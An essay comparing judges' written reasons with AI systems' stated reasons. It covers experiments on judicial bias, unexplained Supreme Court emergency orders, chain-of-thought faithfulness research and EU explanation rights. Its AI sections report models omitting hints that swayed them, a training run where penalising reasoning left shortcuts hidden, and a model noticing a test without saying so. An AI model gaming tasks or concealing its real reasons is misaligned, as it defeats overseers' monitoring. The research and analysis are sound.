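Suppose the tribunal judge in the case about the grandson's trust money is about to refuse the benefit. He tries to write down why money the woman may not spend counts as hers, finds that he can't, and awards the benefit instead. American judges say that such a draft "won't write". Liu quotes several who have had the experience, including Richard Posner, who observed that reasoning can seem sound in the head and half-baked on paper. Writing the reasons corrects the mistake before it has hurt anyone. The judge has to write them himself for this to work, but nobody else has to read them.

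If he had refused her anyway, his explanation would have given the higher tribunal specific reasoning to check. A refusal without reasons could rest on a misread rule, an arithmetic mistake or a doubt about her honesty, and the tribunal would have to guess which. Reasons help the tribunal correct the decision, but only because the tribunal has the power to change it.

Reasons also commit a judge in later cases. Suppose he awards the benefit and writes that money does not count as savings if the claimant may not spend it on herself. Next month the treasurer of a bowling club applies, with the club's funds in his account. The judge must leave those funds out too or explain what makes the treasurer different. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one is committed, though not absolutely,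 to deciding the other cases it covers in the same way.

People don't normally treat their own past choices as binding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out. Somebody who ordered fish last week has no duty to order it again. Judges accept being bound, even though this makes legal reasoning, as Schauer describes it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case". A conscientious judge could hold himself to reasons he never published, but only a reader can catch him if he doesn't, and other judges can learn the rule only by reading it.

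Finally, the losing party, journalists and legal scholars can read a judge's reasons and criticise them. The judge may learn from the criticism, or fear of it may deter him from writing carelessly. This criticism depends on publication, and the first-tier Robodebt rulings were never published.

Most members of the public are probably not the readers whose scrutiny disciplines judges. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments, Engel (2022) reports that a court's reasons had little effect on whether people accepted a contentious ruling. In one set of experiments, the style of reasoning made no difference to people who liked the outcome, but those who disliked it accepted it more readily if the court admitted that the losing side had a point.

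A law clerk could write an opinion that serves the higher court, later judges and the public perfectly well. If clerks wrote every opinion, the only loss would be the second thoughts judges have while writing their own, so the case for judges writing opinions themselves depends on how valuable those second thoughts are.

### Writing before deciding

Liu tested this on 145 serving judges at a training course in Zhejiang province, China, in September 2016. He gave them a case in which three men robbed a Ms Long in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She drove after them to get her bag back and knocked them down, killing one. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, or excessive self-defence, which meant manslaughter.

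About half the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the stolen cash was a bribe she had taken that day. Another trial would deal with the bribery, so the bribe should have made no difference to this one. Liu then had some judges go straight to the verdict, some write down reasons first, and some wait one minute before proceeding. The table gives the results from his dissertation.

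| | Went straight to the verdict | Wrote reasons first | Paused for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | 2.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average sentence, bribe not mentioned (years) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Convictions, bribe mentioned | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| Convictions, bribe not mentioned | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Average time before deciding (seconds) | 206 | 322 | 284 |
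| Average confidence in the decision | 72% | 64% | 66% |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the average sentence among judges who went straight to the verdict, but only about a third of a year among those who first wrote their reasons or paused. The published article, Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, also concludes that writing reasons reduces the influence of dislike and that a forced pause has much the same effect.

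Each group had only 20 to 27 judges. In the dissertation, the reduction from writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction from pausing narrowly missed that standard. The same judges also sentenced a waiter who had stolen from his co-workers, and some of them learned that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added roughly a year whether judges decided directly, wrote first or paused. This makes the result more believable, because it means writing and pausing did not simply make judges ignore whatever they had read about a defendant.

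The pause is the more informative of the two results because judges who paused produced nothing that anyone could read, reverse or quote back at them, so fear of a reader cannot explain why they were fairer to Ms Long. The most likely explanation is that they thought for longer and distrusted their first reaction, which would also explain their lower confidence. But pausing works only on a judge who already believes that the bribe is irrelevant and who, given a minute, would rather decide without it. A judge who thinks corrupt officials deserve whatever they get could spend the minute looking for arguments to convict Ms Long.

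Requiring written reasons may be worthwhile even if a minute's pause is enough, because a written opinion is at least evidence that somebody thought about the case, whereas a judge can spend a compulsory minute thinking about something else. Writing may also achieve more than a pause. The bribe raised the conviction rate by about 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and 14 among those who paused, but not at all among those who wrote. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot establish whether writing works better than pausing.

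The result is also difficult to apply to courts because Liu asked the judges to write down reasons both for acquitting Ms Long and for convicting her, while an ordinary opinion argues for one result. Having to look for the opposing argument may explain much of the effect. Liu cites a study in which car experts valuing a car were less swayed by a misleading figure after discussing reasons against it.

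Another experiment in the dissertation is closer to what courts do. The judges considered a case in which a poor man, rushing his wife to hospital on his motorcycle to give birth, hit and injured another man. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. All the judges gave both reasons and a decision, and Liu varied only the order. Those who wrote their reasons first awarded 183,490 yuan on average, about a third more than the 138,402 yuan awarded by those who decided first. Both groups wrote for the same reader, so the difference cannot be due to who the reader was.

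Liu also tested the effect of readers directly by telling some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions. He found no difference between these judges and the others. This is weak evidence that an audience has no influence, because the students would not have known whose decisions they were discussing.

In the third experiment of the 2018 article, Liu tested delegation. Many American judges have law clerks draft their opinions, and Liu set up a similar arrangement, in which the judge decides and somebody else writes the reasons. Delegation strengthened the bias. Perhaps a judge who knows that someone else will find the arguments feels freer to follow a first impression. If so, a well-written opinion is poor evidence that the judge thought hard about the case, and a court that requires opinions but lets clerks write them may help its readers a good deal while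 making its judges less careful.

### Reasons that hide causes

Outside experiments, judges have usually formed a view of a case before they start writing, and a skilled lawyer can justify many views. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that legally irrelevant facts influenced serving Chinese judges. They then examined how the judges defended their decisions. Some stretched a legal standard or concept, some found that a law did or did not apply, and others inferred or denied that one event had caused another or that it was foreseeable. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same facts.

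Ms Long's case shows how easily this can happen. A judge who dislikes her can write that the robbery was over once the men fled, so the chase was revenge, while one who pities her can write that the robbery continued for as long as they had her bag. Either opinion would look respectable and leave out the bribe.

Engel suggests that the timing of writing could reconcile this study with Liu's. Judges who write before deciding become less biased, while those who write afterwards may rationalise a decision that bias has already shaped. This explanation also fits the motorcycle experiment. But a rule requiring judges to write before deciding would be almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can order a judge to have no opinion until she starts writing.

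American judges are no more open about what influences their decisions. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions followed their sympathies and showed no clear link to the law, while the students' decisions followed the law and showed no clear link to their sympathies. According to Liu, the defendant's personal characteristics influenced judges in an earlier study by the same researchers, but the judges explained their verdicts by discussing precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics.

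Judges sometimes leave a legitimate influence on their decision out of their written reasons. China's highest court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small number of officially selected cases, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays little part in their work. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges up to an hour to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Each judge received one of three precedents. Of those given the precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, 60 per cent reversed his conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those given the two weaker precedents. The judges spent about three times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute, but only 29 per cent mentioned it in their reasons.

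There was nothing improper about being influenced by a precedent, and the judges were used to a rule against citing one. Yet a losing party who read those reasons would not know that the earlier case had mattered, and could not argue on appeal that it was different. (Researchers ask the same question about AI explanations, under the name of faithfulness.)

A judge's written reasons limit what she can do even when they conceal her real motive. She can act on her dislike of Ms Long only if she can find a legal argument for convicting her, and a higher court can reject a bad argument without learning why she made it. Her reasons also constrain her in later cases. If she writes that nobody may chase a robber who has fled, she makes it harder to acquit the next driver who does so, whom she may like. Giving reasons restrains her least in close cases, where there are respectable arguments on both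 sides and dislike can decide between them. To find such bias, a tribunal would have to compare her decisions across many similar defendants, because her opinions would not show it.

### Which biases, and which rules

Giving reasons probably reduces some biases more than others. To study the rules that make government agencies justify their regulations, Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, had a nationally representative sample of citizens evaluate policies. They required some of them to give reasons, to weigh costs against benefits, or to do both. Giving reasons made people pay more attention to how much was at stake, but barely reduced their tendency to prefer policies from their own party. Cost-benefit analysis did reduce that tendency, and the improvement seemed to come from attempting the analysis rather than from getting it right.

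Chen and Libgober suggest that giving reasons can curb a gut reaction but not a bias that distorts how people read the evidence. That would be consistent with Liu's findings about dislike. It may also help explain why American appeal judges, who routinely write reasons, still reverse trial judges from the other party more often. But Chen and Libgober's participants were not officials, and Spamann and Klöhn's results with law students are a reason not to assume that other people will behave as judges do.

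The kind of reason a legal system accepts may matter as much as the duty to give one, because a judge who is allowed to appeal to policy has more ways to reach the result she wants. Katz (2025) tested 339 legal practitioners and 300 laypeople and found that sympathy for a litigant swayed them less if they were told to follow the plain meaning of a law, and more if they were told to consider what the legislature had intended or what policy would be best.

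Sticking to the text of a rule can produce an obviously unfair result. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that earlier research on reasons had concentrated on bias and neglected these hard cases. They designed four preregistered experiments to test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a rule when following it would be unfair. They also tested Schauer's idea of commitment by examining whether a precedent that bends a rule in a hard case influences a later easy one, and how giving reasons affects that influence.

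A duty to give reasons could make judges less merciful, because a judge who explains why she spared one litigant may create an exception for people who don't deserve it. If she spares him quietly, she helps only him. Liu's motorcycle case suggests this effect, since the judges who wrote reasons first were harder on the poor man. Liu counts this as an improvement because they followed the law more closely, but someone who thought the law too harsh on him might count it as a loss.

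### Orders without reasons

Recent emergency orders from the US Supreme Court show what lower courts lose when the justices don't explain their decisions. In an ordinary case, the justices read full briefs, hear argument and publish an opinion. On the emergency docket, which critics call the shadow docket, they decide quickly whether a policy may operate while a lawsuit against it continues. Typically a trial judge has blocked the policy with an injunction, and the government asks the justices for a stay, which would suspend the injunction. Many of the resulting orders give no reasons and do not show how each justice voted.

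The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026) cites a count of 30 emergency requests to the Supreme Court by the second Trump administration between 20 January and 6 November 2025, compared with 19 in the four years of the Biden administration. The justices granted 24 of the 30. Some observers attribute this success partly to the government choosing its cases carefully. Morales's *A Troubling Milestone* (2026) reports that in the term that ended in October 2025, the Court for the first time decided more cases through emergency requests than after argument.

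When the Supreme Court stays a trial judge's injunction without explanation, she can't tell whether the justices think that the policy is lawful, that these plaintiffs had no right to sue, that her injunction was too broad, or that the government would suffer more than the plaintiffs while the case continues. She could block the same policy for different plaintiffs if the justices objected only to these plaintiffs' right to sue, but not if they think the policy is lawful. The legal scholar William Eskridge told WGCU (2025) that lower courts "literally don't know what arguments the Supreme Court adopted". According to Reason, more than three dozen federal judges told The New York Times that the Court's orders had left them confused about how to proceed.

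In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the government withdraw legal protection from Venezuelan immigrants. According to SCOTUSblog, only one sentence of the order addressed the specific legal issue, and it did not explain the Court's reasoning. When the case returned to Judge Edward Chen, he wrote a 69-page opinion. In another case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in dissent that her colleagues had left the trial court "without any guidance about how this litigation should proceed", as Balls & Strikes reported. A study by Chen and Frankenreiter found that trial judges do follow new rulings from higher courts when those rulings settle a point of law. But judges can learn very little from an unexplained order.

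The best defence of these orders comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She has said that the justices must act "on a short fuse", without full briefing, and that a full opinion at this stage "risks a lock-in effect" when the case comes back for a final decision. Because reasons commit the people who give them, as Schauer argues, a court that has had only two weeks to think may be wise not to give any. An order that waits for a proper opinion could also come too late if an election or an execution is days away.

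Her defence is persuasive as long as the order affects only its own case. In August 2025, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch rebuked a trial judge for failing to follow an earlier emergency decision, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. In his view, "vertical stare decisis", the duty to follow a higher court's precedents, covers the justices' reasoning in emergency cases too. That is a fair demand when the justices have given their reasoning, but when they haven't, it would bind lower courts to a commitment that the justices have declined to make themselves. More than 175 former judges told the Court in a brief that its unexplained emergency orders are not binding (*Stare decisis amicus brief*, 2026).

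McFadden and Kapoor (2025) propose a sensible compromise, in which an order binds lower courts only as far as its explanation allows. A majority opinion would bind in full. An unexplained grant would bind only on the points the justices had to decide in order to make it, and an unexplained refusal would normally not bind at all. Trial judges would still have to work out what those points were, and they often disagree about that.

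The public also has to guess what unexplained orders mean, and interested parties are quick to offer their own readings. Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why* recounts that after one such order about the Education Department, a White House spokeswoman announced that the Court had recognised the president's "absolute constitutional authority" over federal agencies. Because the order gave no reasons, nobody could refute her by quoting it. In September 2026, the justices used standard wording to suspend a trial court's order about Missouri's electoral map, and many people could not tell whether the lawsuit was over. Vladeck (2026), in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, explained that such wording only freezes a ruling during the appeal.

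A bill in Congress, the Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, would require the justices to publish their reasons and votes when they grant or refuse this kind of relief. Justice Elena Kagan has also said that the Court should explain its emergency decisions, and some observers think it already does so more often than it used to. An explanation could be much shorter than a full opinion. A sentence saying that these plaintiffs probably had no right to sue would take little time to write, and the word "probably" would leave the justices free to change their minds. The trial judge would also know from that sentence whether she could hear the next case.

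## What an AI system's stated reasons are worth

The US Supreme Court can decline to explain an emergency order, but a language model will explain almost any decision when asked. The explanation usually reads well and is easy to generate, but it may have little to do with what produced the decision. That is a problem for a claimant who needs to know what to argue on appeal and for an operator who wants to predict the next decision.

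### Reasons written before and after the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage in which they work through a problem before answering it. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. A chain of thought can therefore change the answer that follows, but an explanation written after the answer cannot change it.

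Suppose an AI system is deciding the benefit claim of the woman who holds money in trust for her grandson. If it writes that the money belongs to the grandson and then awards the benefit, that sentence may be why she won. If it awards the benefit first and writes the sentence only when asked for an explanation, the sentence had no effect on the award. The explanation might still be accurate, but the way the system produced it doesn't make that likely.

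Reasons that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, but they may not. A model does a lot of computation that never appears in its text, and that computation may determine the answer before the model writes any reasons, just as a judge may decide a case before she starts writing the opinion.

It is easy to get a model to explain an answer it did not give. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, needed worked examples to put in prompts, so they had models answer questions and then explain their answers step by step. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it the correct answer and had it explain that instead. On average, these explanations made more useful examples than explanations of the wrong answers did, but they cannot describe how the model reached its own answer.

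Researchers call an AI system's stated reasons faithful to the degree that they report what produced the decision, whether or not those reasons are good. If a system refuses a claim because of the claimant's surname, citing the surname is faithful. A legal argument for the refusal can be unfaithful, however strong it is, if the system would have refused the claim without it.

### Planting a hint

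Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its stated ones, so researchers plant a known reason and check whether the model states it.

An operator could test the benefits system by running the woman's claim several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the system awards the benefit nearly every time. The operator then adds a note in which a caseworker writes that he thinks the claimant is over the savings limit, changes nothing else, and runs the claim several more times. If the system now refuses it nearly every time, the note made the difference. If the system's stated reasons discuss the savings limit at length but never mention the note, they omit the one thing the operator knows changed the decision.

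Researchers at Anthropic published a well-known version of this test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven newer models and also checked for the opposite error, where a model credits a hint that made no difference. They asked general-knowledge questions, added a user's suggested answer, and told each model to finish with a line naming whatever its answer relied on, or "none". They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at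 most one of the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or had adopted it but also gave that answer in at least three reruns. They dropped the cases in between.

Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. The other two gave credit more often, but not very accurately. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of the influential suggestions and 65 per cent of the non-influential ones, so its acknowledgements gave almost no indication of which suggestions had influenced it. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and 23 per cent of the non-influential ones.

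A model that falsely credits a user's suggestion for its answer deprives her of information. If the model would have given the same answer without her suggestion, she has something like a second opinion, but if it is only repeating her, she learns nothing new. When the model credits her in both cases, she cannot tell which has happened.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two errors in a score called balanced accuracy. It is the average of two shares: the influential suggestions that a model credits and the non-influential ones that it does not. GPT-5.5 scored (55 + 77)/2, or 66 per cent. None of the eleven models scored higher, and a model that gave credit at random would score 50 per cent.

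These results do not show whether models have become more or less faithful since 2025, because Anthropic's researchers read the chain of thought, while Zhou and colleagues read the final answer. Models tend to acknowledge a misleading hint more often in their reasoning than in the answer. This matters because a claimant may receive only the answer.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI is using recurrent depth, a technique that can make written reasoning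 less faithful. According to the report, nobody has yet seen this cause trouble in Astra.

One weakness of the planted-hint test is that its results depend partly on chance. Suppose that, without the suggestion, a model would give the suggested answer exactly half the time. In four reruns, it has a 5 in 16 chance of giving that answer once or not at all, and the same chance of giving it three or four times. The same suggestion can therefore count as influential in one round of testing but not in another. More reruns would reduce this problem but make the test more expensive.

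The test has a deeper problem when a decision has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the system refuses a claim both because the claimant's savings are too high and because the form arrived late. Removing either fact doesn't change the refusal, so the test counts neither as influential, although together they explain the whole decision. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim to measure only whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not what the model relied on internally. There are other measures of faithfulness, but Dhaini and colleagues found that two recent ones can disagree substantially about the same explanations.

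### Penalising what the reasons reveal

An operator who reads in a chain of thought that the model plans to cheat will be tempted to train it not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

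Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

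If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning them, and shortcuts increased in proportion to their signs, it would have taken 126 at the end, 46 of them without mentioning them. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

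This was one small run, and Google did not use the model in any product. The rise in shortcuts may be unrelated to the penalty, since models often find more of them as training continues. There is better evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. In a comparable run where Google kept the reasoning out of the grading, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before.

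Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is hard to follow. Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Redwood points out that such accidents can make misbehaviour look like an honest error, because the model's intention no longer appears in its reasoning. A later model may also learn to leave out its intentions if its developer trains it on an affected model's reasoning. Redwood also says that Anthropic's published risk assessments do not rely much on reading chains of thought, which limits the damage.

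This may also apply to judges. A higher court would certainly reverse a judge who wrote that she disbelieved a witness because of his accent. The reversal might teach her to ignore accents, or it might teach her to write that his answers were vague. China's rule against citing ordinary precedents seems to have changed what the judges in the war crimes experiment wrote rather than how they decided, since most of them left the precedent out of their reasons.

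Courts have some protection against this. Appeal judges review the result as well as the opinion, and they can affirm a correct result that rests on a bad argument, so a judge has little to lose by being candid about a correct decision and little to gain by hiding why she made an indefensible one. Immunity and tenure also help, because a judge who could lose her post for an unpopular reason would have far more cause to write a bland one. People who defend these protections seldom make this argument, but it applies to AI systems better than the arguments about independence do. An operator who wants informative reasons should correct the system's decisions without penalizing the reasons it gives.

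The comparison with judges has limits. A judge who hides her reason must either know what it was or deceive herself about it, but training can make a model less likely to produce certain words without anything in the model that amounts to a decision to conceal.

### Checks that courts lack

A court cannot give a judge the same case twice with one fact changed, because she would remember it. Researchers have to compare groups of judges, so they cannot tell whether Ms Long's bribe affected any particular judge. The operator of an AI system can run the same claim a hundred times, run it a hundred more with only the claimant's nationality changed, and compare the results.

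Such reruns don't rely on the stated reasons, which makes them the most useful check on this list. But if the operator changes a claimant's nationality and leaves her name and birthplace unchanged, the system may respond to those. To run the test, the operator must have kept a copy of the version that made the original decision. A claimant cannot run the test herself, so it protects her only if the operator or a tribunal is willing to run it for her.

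Zhou and colleagues used reruns to train models to report what influenced them. They collected a model's own answers, used the reruns to work out which pieces of information had influenced those answers, and replaced only the final line of each response with an accurate one. If a suggestion had changed the answer, they named it in the new line and added that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise they wrote "none". They then trained the model on the corrected responses.

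The balanced accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49 to 86 per cent. All four models trained this way scored between 85 and 90 per cent, higher than all eleven frontier models, which had received only instructions. Training on the same lines in shuffled order produced no improvement, so the models had not merely learned a format. A model trained to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought scored 74 per cent in its reasoning but 50 per cent, no better than chance, in its final answer.

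In Google's accident, the penalty depended on how the model's reasoning looked. Zhou and colleagues instead based their training on whether the final line was true, which they could check without reading the reasoning. Nobody could train judges this way, because nobody can establish what a judge would have decided without the bribe.

Even after training, Qwen3-8B misreported what had influenced its answer in 339 of 2,121 cases, about one in six, mostly by citing information that matched the answer but hadn't affected it, or by omitting information that had. Training on several kinds of information partly improved its reporting on other kinds, but training only on users' suggestions made its reporting on everything else worse. A benefits system that had learned to disclose the influence of caseworkers' notes might therefore be no more likely to disclose the influence of a claimant's nationality.

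Another approach takes the decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's entry rules and the patient's record into logical formulas. It marks each fact as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy, or unknown. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then makes the decision and logs each step. VERDICT builds its explanation from that log. It also computes the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.

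That last feature allows a simple test. If VERDICT reports that a patient is ineligible because her cancer has not reached stage IV, someone can change the record to stage IV and see whether the decision flips. Within the formulas it always will, because the solver's reasons produced the decision. On two sets of 552 and 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT was also more accurate than the systems its designers compared it with, and clinicians preferred its explanations.

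The weak point is the translation of legal rules into formulas. If a language model translated the savings rule but left out the exception for trust money, the solver would wrongly refuse the grandmother's claim, and its explanation would still show accurately how it reached that decision. A tribunal could at least find the missing exception by reading the formulas. Vaguer legal questions are a bigger problem. The outcome of Ms Long's case depends on whether the robbery was over when she gave chase, and a language model would have to settle that before the solver could start. Any bias against her would enter at that point, and the solver's logic would not remove it.

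Finally, researchers can try to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first turns the numbers inside a language model into ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct those numbers from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain about the model's internal state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model had apparently registered that it was being tested but had not written this in its output. Other methods supported the finding.

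A court would find a tool like this extraordinary if it worked on people. But its training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not faithfulness, so a translation may mix real information with plausible invention. Lindsey says Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

### Whether the decision rests on reasons at all

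These checks assume that an AI system's decision could rest on a good reason and that the difficulty is verifying it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that such a decision could never rest on a good reason. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in earlier texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain arrangements of letters tend to follow certain others. That may explain the order, but it offers no justification for it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

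The monster would also print a flawless opinion, but Afrouzi argues that its order did not rest on that opinion. He holds that every AI system that works from correlations is in the same position, however accurate it becomes, and even if it is conscious. He deliberately sets a low standard for human judges. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least an attempt at justification.

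The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks persuasive written arguments are enough, and that once AI judges can produce them, there will be little reason to prefer human judges. Afrouzi replies that in many cases the law permits more than one outcome. In those cases, an outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a justification written afterward cannot supply that process. This is a good reply because it addresses the cases in which nobody can check the answer against anything else.

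Unfortunately, those are also the cases in which judges' reasons restrain them least. If a judge convicts Ms Long because of the bribe but writes about the timing of the chase, her decision did not rest on her opinion either. Afrouzi replies to this objection that showing human judges lack real reasons would discredit them without justifying the use of AI judges. He adds that we know the AI judge lacks real reasons, while we can only suspect it of the human judge.

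Afrouzi is logically right that one failure does not excuse another. But experiments now support what was only suspected about judges, at least about groups of them, and nobody concludes that losing parties may ignore their judgments. Legal systems evidently require less than Afrouzi does. They require an argument that survives scrutiny and some assurance that having to make it influences the decision. Whether a model's reasoning influences its answers has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between systems.

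Afrouzi's premise about AI is also open to question. He says that an AI system "deciding" a case is only predicting what people will regard as correct. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a model trained this way is not simply predicting someone's opinion. Afrouzi could answer that it still runs on correlations. But he refuses to reduce a judge's reasoning to activity in her brain, and he would need a better argument than he gives for reducing a chain of thought that changes the answer to statistics.

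VERDICT is a harder case for him. Its solver rejects a patient because a rule excludes her, which meets his low standard. He confines his argument to systems that work from correlations, so it applies to VERDICT's translation step but not to its solver. He also concedes that he may not have solved the problem posed by juries, which give no reasons.

A related argument is that a court's authority depends on a justification that a human judge "has authored and can defend". The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira makes it in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). Taken literally, the requirement that the judge author the justification would call into question the authority of the many American opinions that law clerks draft. The requirement that the judge be able to defend it is more plausible,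 and a judge who had used an AI system to prepare a draft could still meet it.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, take nearly the opposite view from Afrouzi's. They argue that accountability has always meant judging the account someone offers, never the hidden process behind it, so an auditor can use a model's rationale even if the model produced it after the fact. They trained three small models on examples that broke ordinary norms of fairness. The models then tended to justify their choices by self-interest and to defend secrecy with respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries". The rationales therefore contained traces of the training data, whether or not they accurately described how the models made their choices.

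A stated reason can usually help correct a decision even if it wasn't the real reason, because a tribunal can reject a bad argument without knowing what lay behind it. But an unfaithful reason is worth less from a model than from a judge. Lawyers can hold a judge to her published reason in the next case, while a model's stated reason doesn't constrain its later decisions unless the operator stores it and checks whether the system follows it.

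### What European law requires

People in the European Union already have some legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of the agency's automated assessment of her credit.

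The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest against the agency's.

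The ruling requires reasons to be intelligible and, through the words "actually applied", faithful. An operator who forwards a language model's own explanation will probably give intelligible reasons, but they may well not be faithful. The court also suggested a better method, saying it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. An operator can find that out by rerunning the case with changed data, without relying on the model's explanation.

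Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the data protection rule misses, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits or creditworthiness, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. That wording emphasises intelligibility more than faithfulness. An explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful, but the article does not require anyone to test whether the reasons are faithful.

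The Act as passed in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not list Article 86, but it would postpone the rule that defines a high-risk system, and the right in Article 86 is hard to enforce without that definition. The data protection rule is safer to rely on for someone refused credit by a fully automated system.

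## Recusal and conflicts of interest

A judge who owns shares in a bank could write an honest, well-argued opinion in the bank's favour, and the losing tenant would still have good reason to object. Recusal takes the judge off the case before she decides anything. It works by selecting another judge to hear the case, so it does not depend on the first judge learning or fearing anything.

### Two tests and a constitutional minimum

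Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code, whose official text is on GovInfo, sets out when federal judges must step aside. It contains a general test and a list of specific conflicts. The list requires a judge to leave a case if, for example, she is biased against a party, has personal knowledge of disputed facts, or worked on the matter as a lawyer before becoming a judge. She must also leave if she or her spouse has a financial interest in a party, even a single share. PolicyRisk's *Title 28 Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* summarises the exceptions. An ordinary holding in a mutual fund usually does not count. A judge who discovers a conflicting investment after putting substantial time into a case can stay if she gives up the investment, provided the result of the case would not have affected it.

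The general test requires a judge to step aside whenever her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". It depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, so a judge who is sure she can be fair may still have to step aside. The parties can waive this objection once she has told them the facts, but they cannot waive a conflict on the list of specific conflicts.

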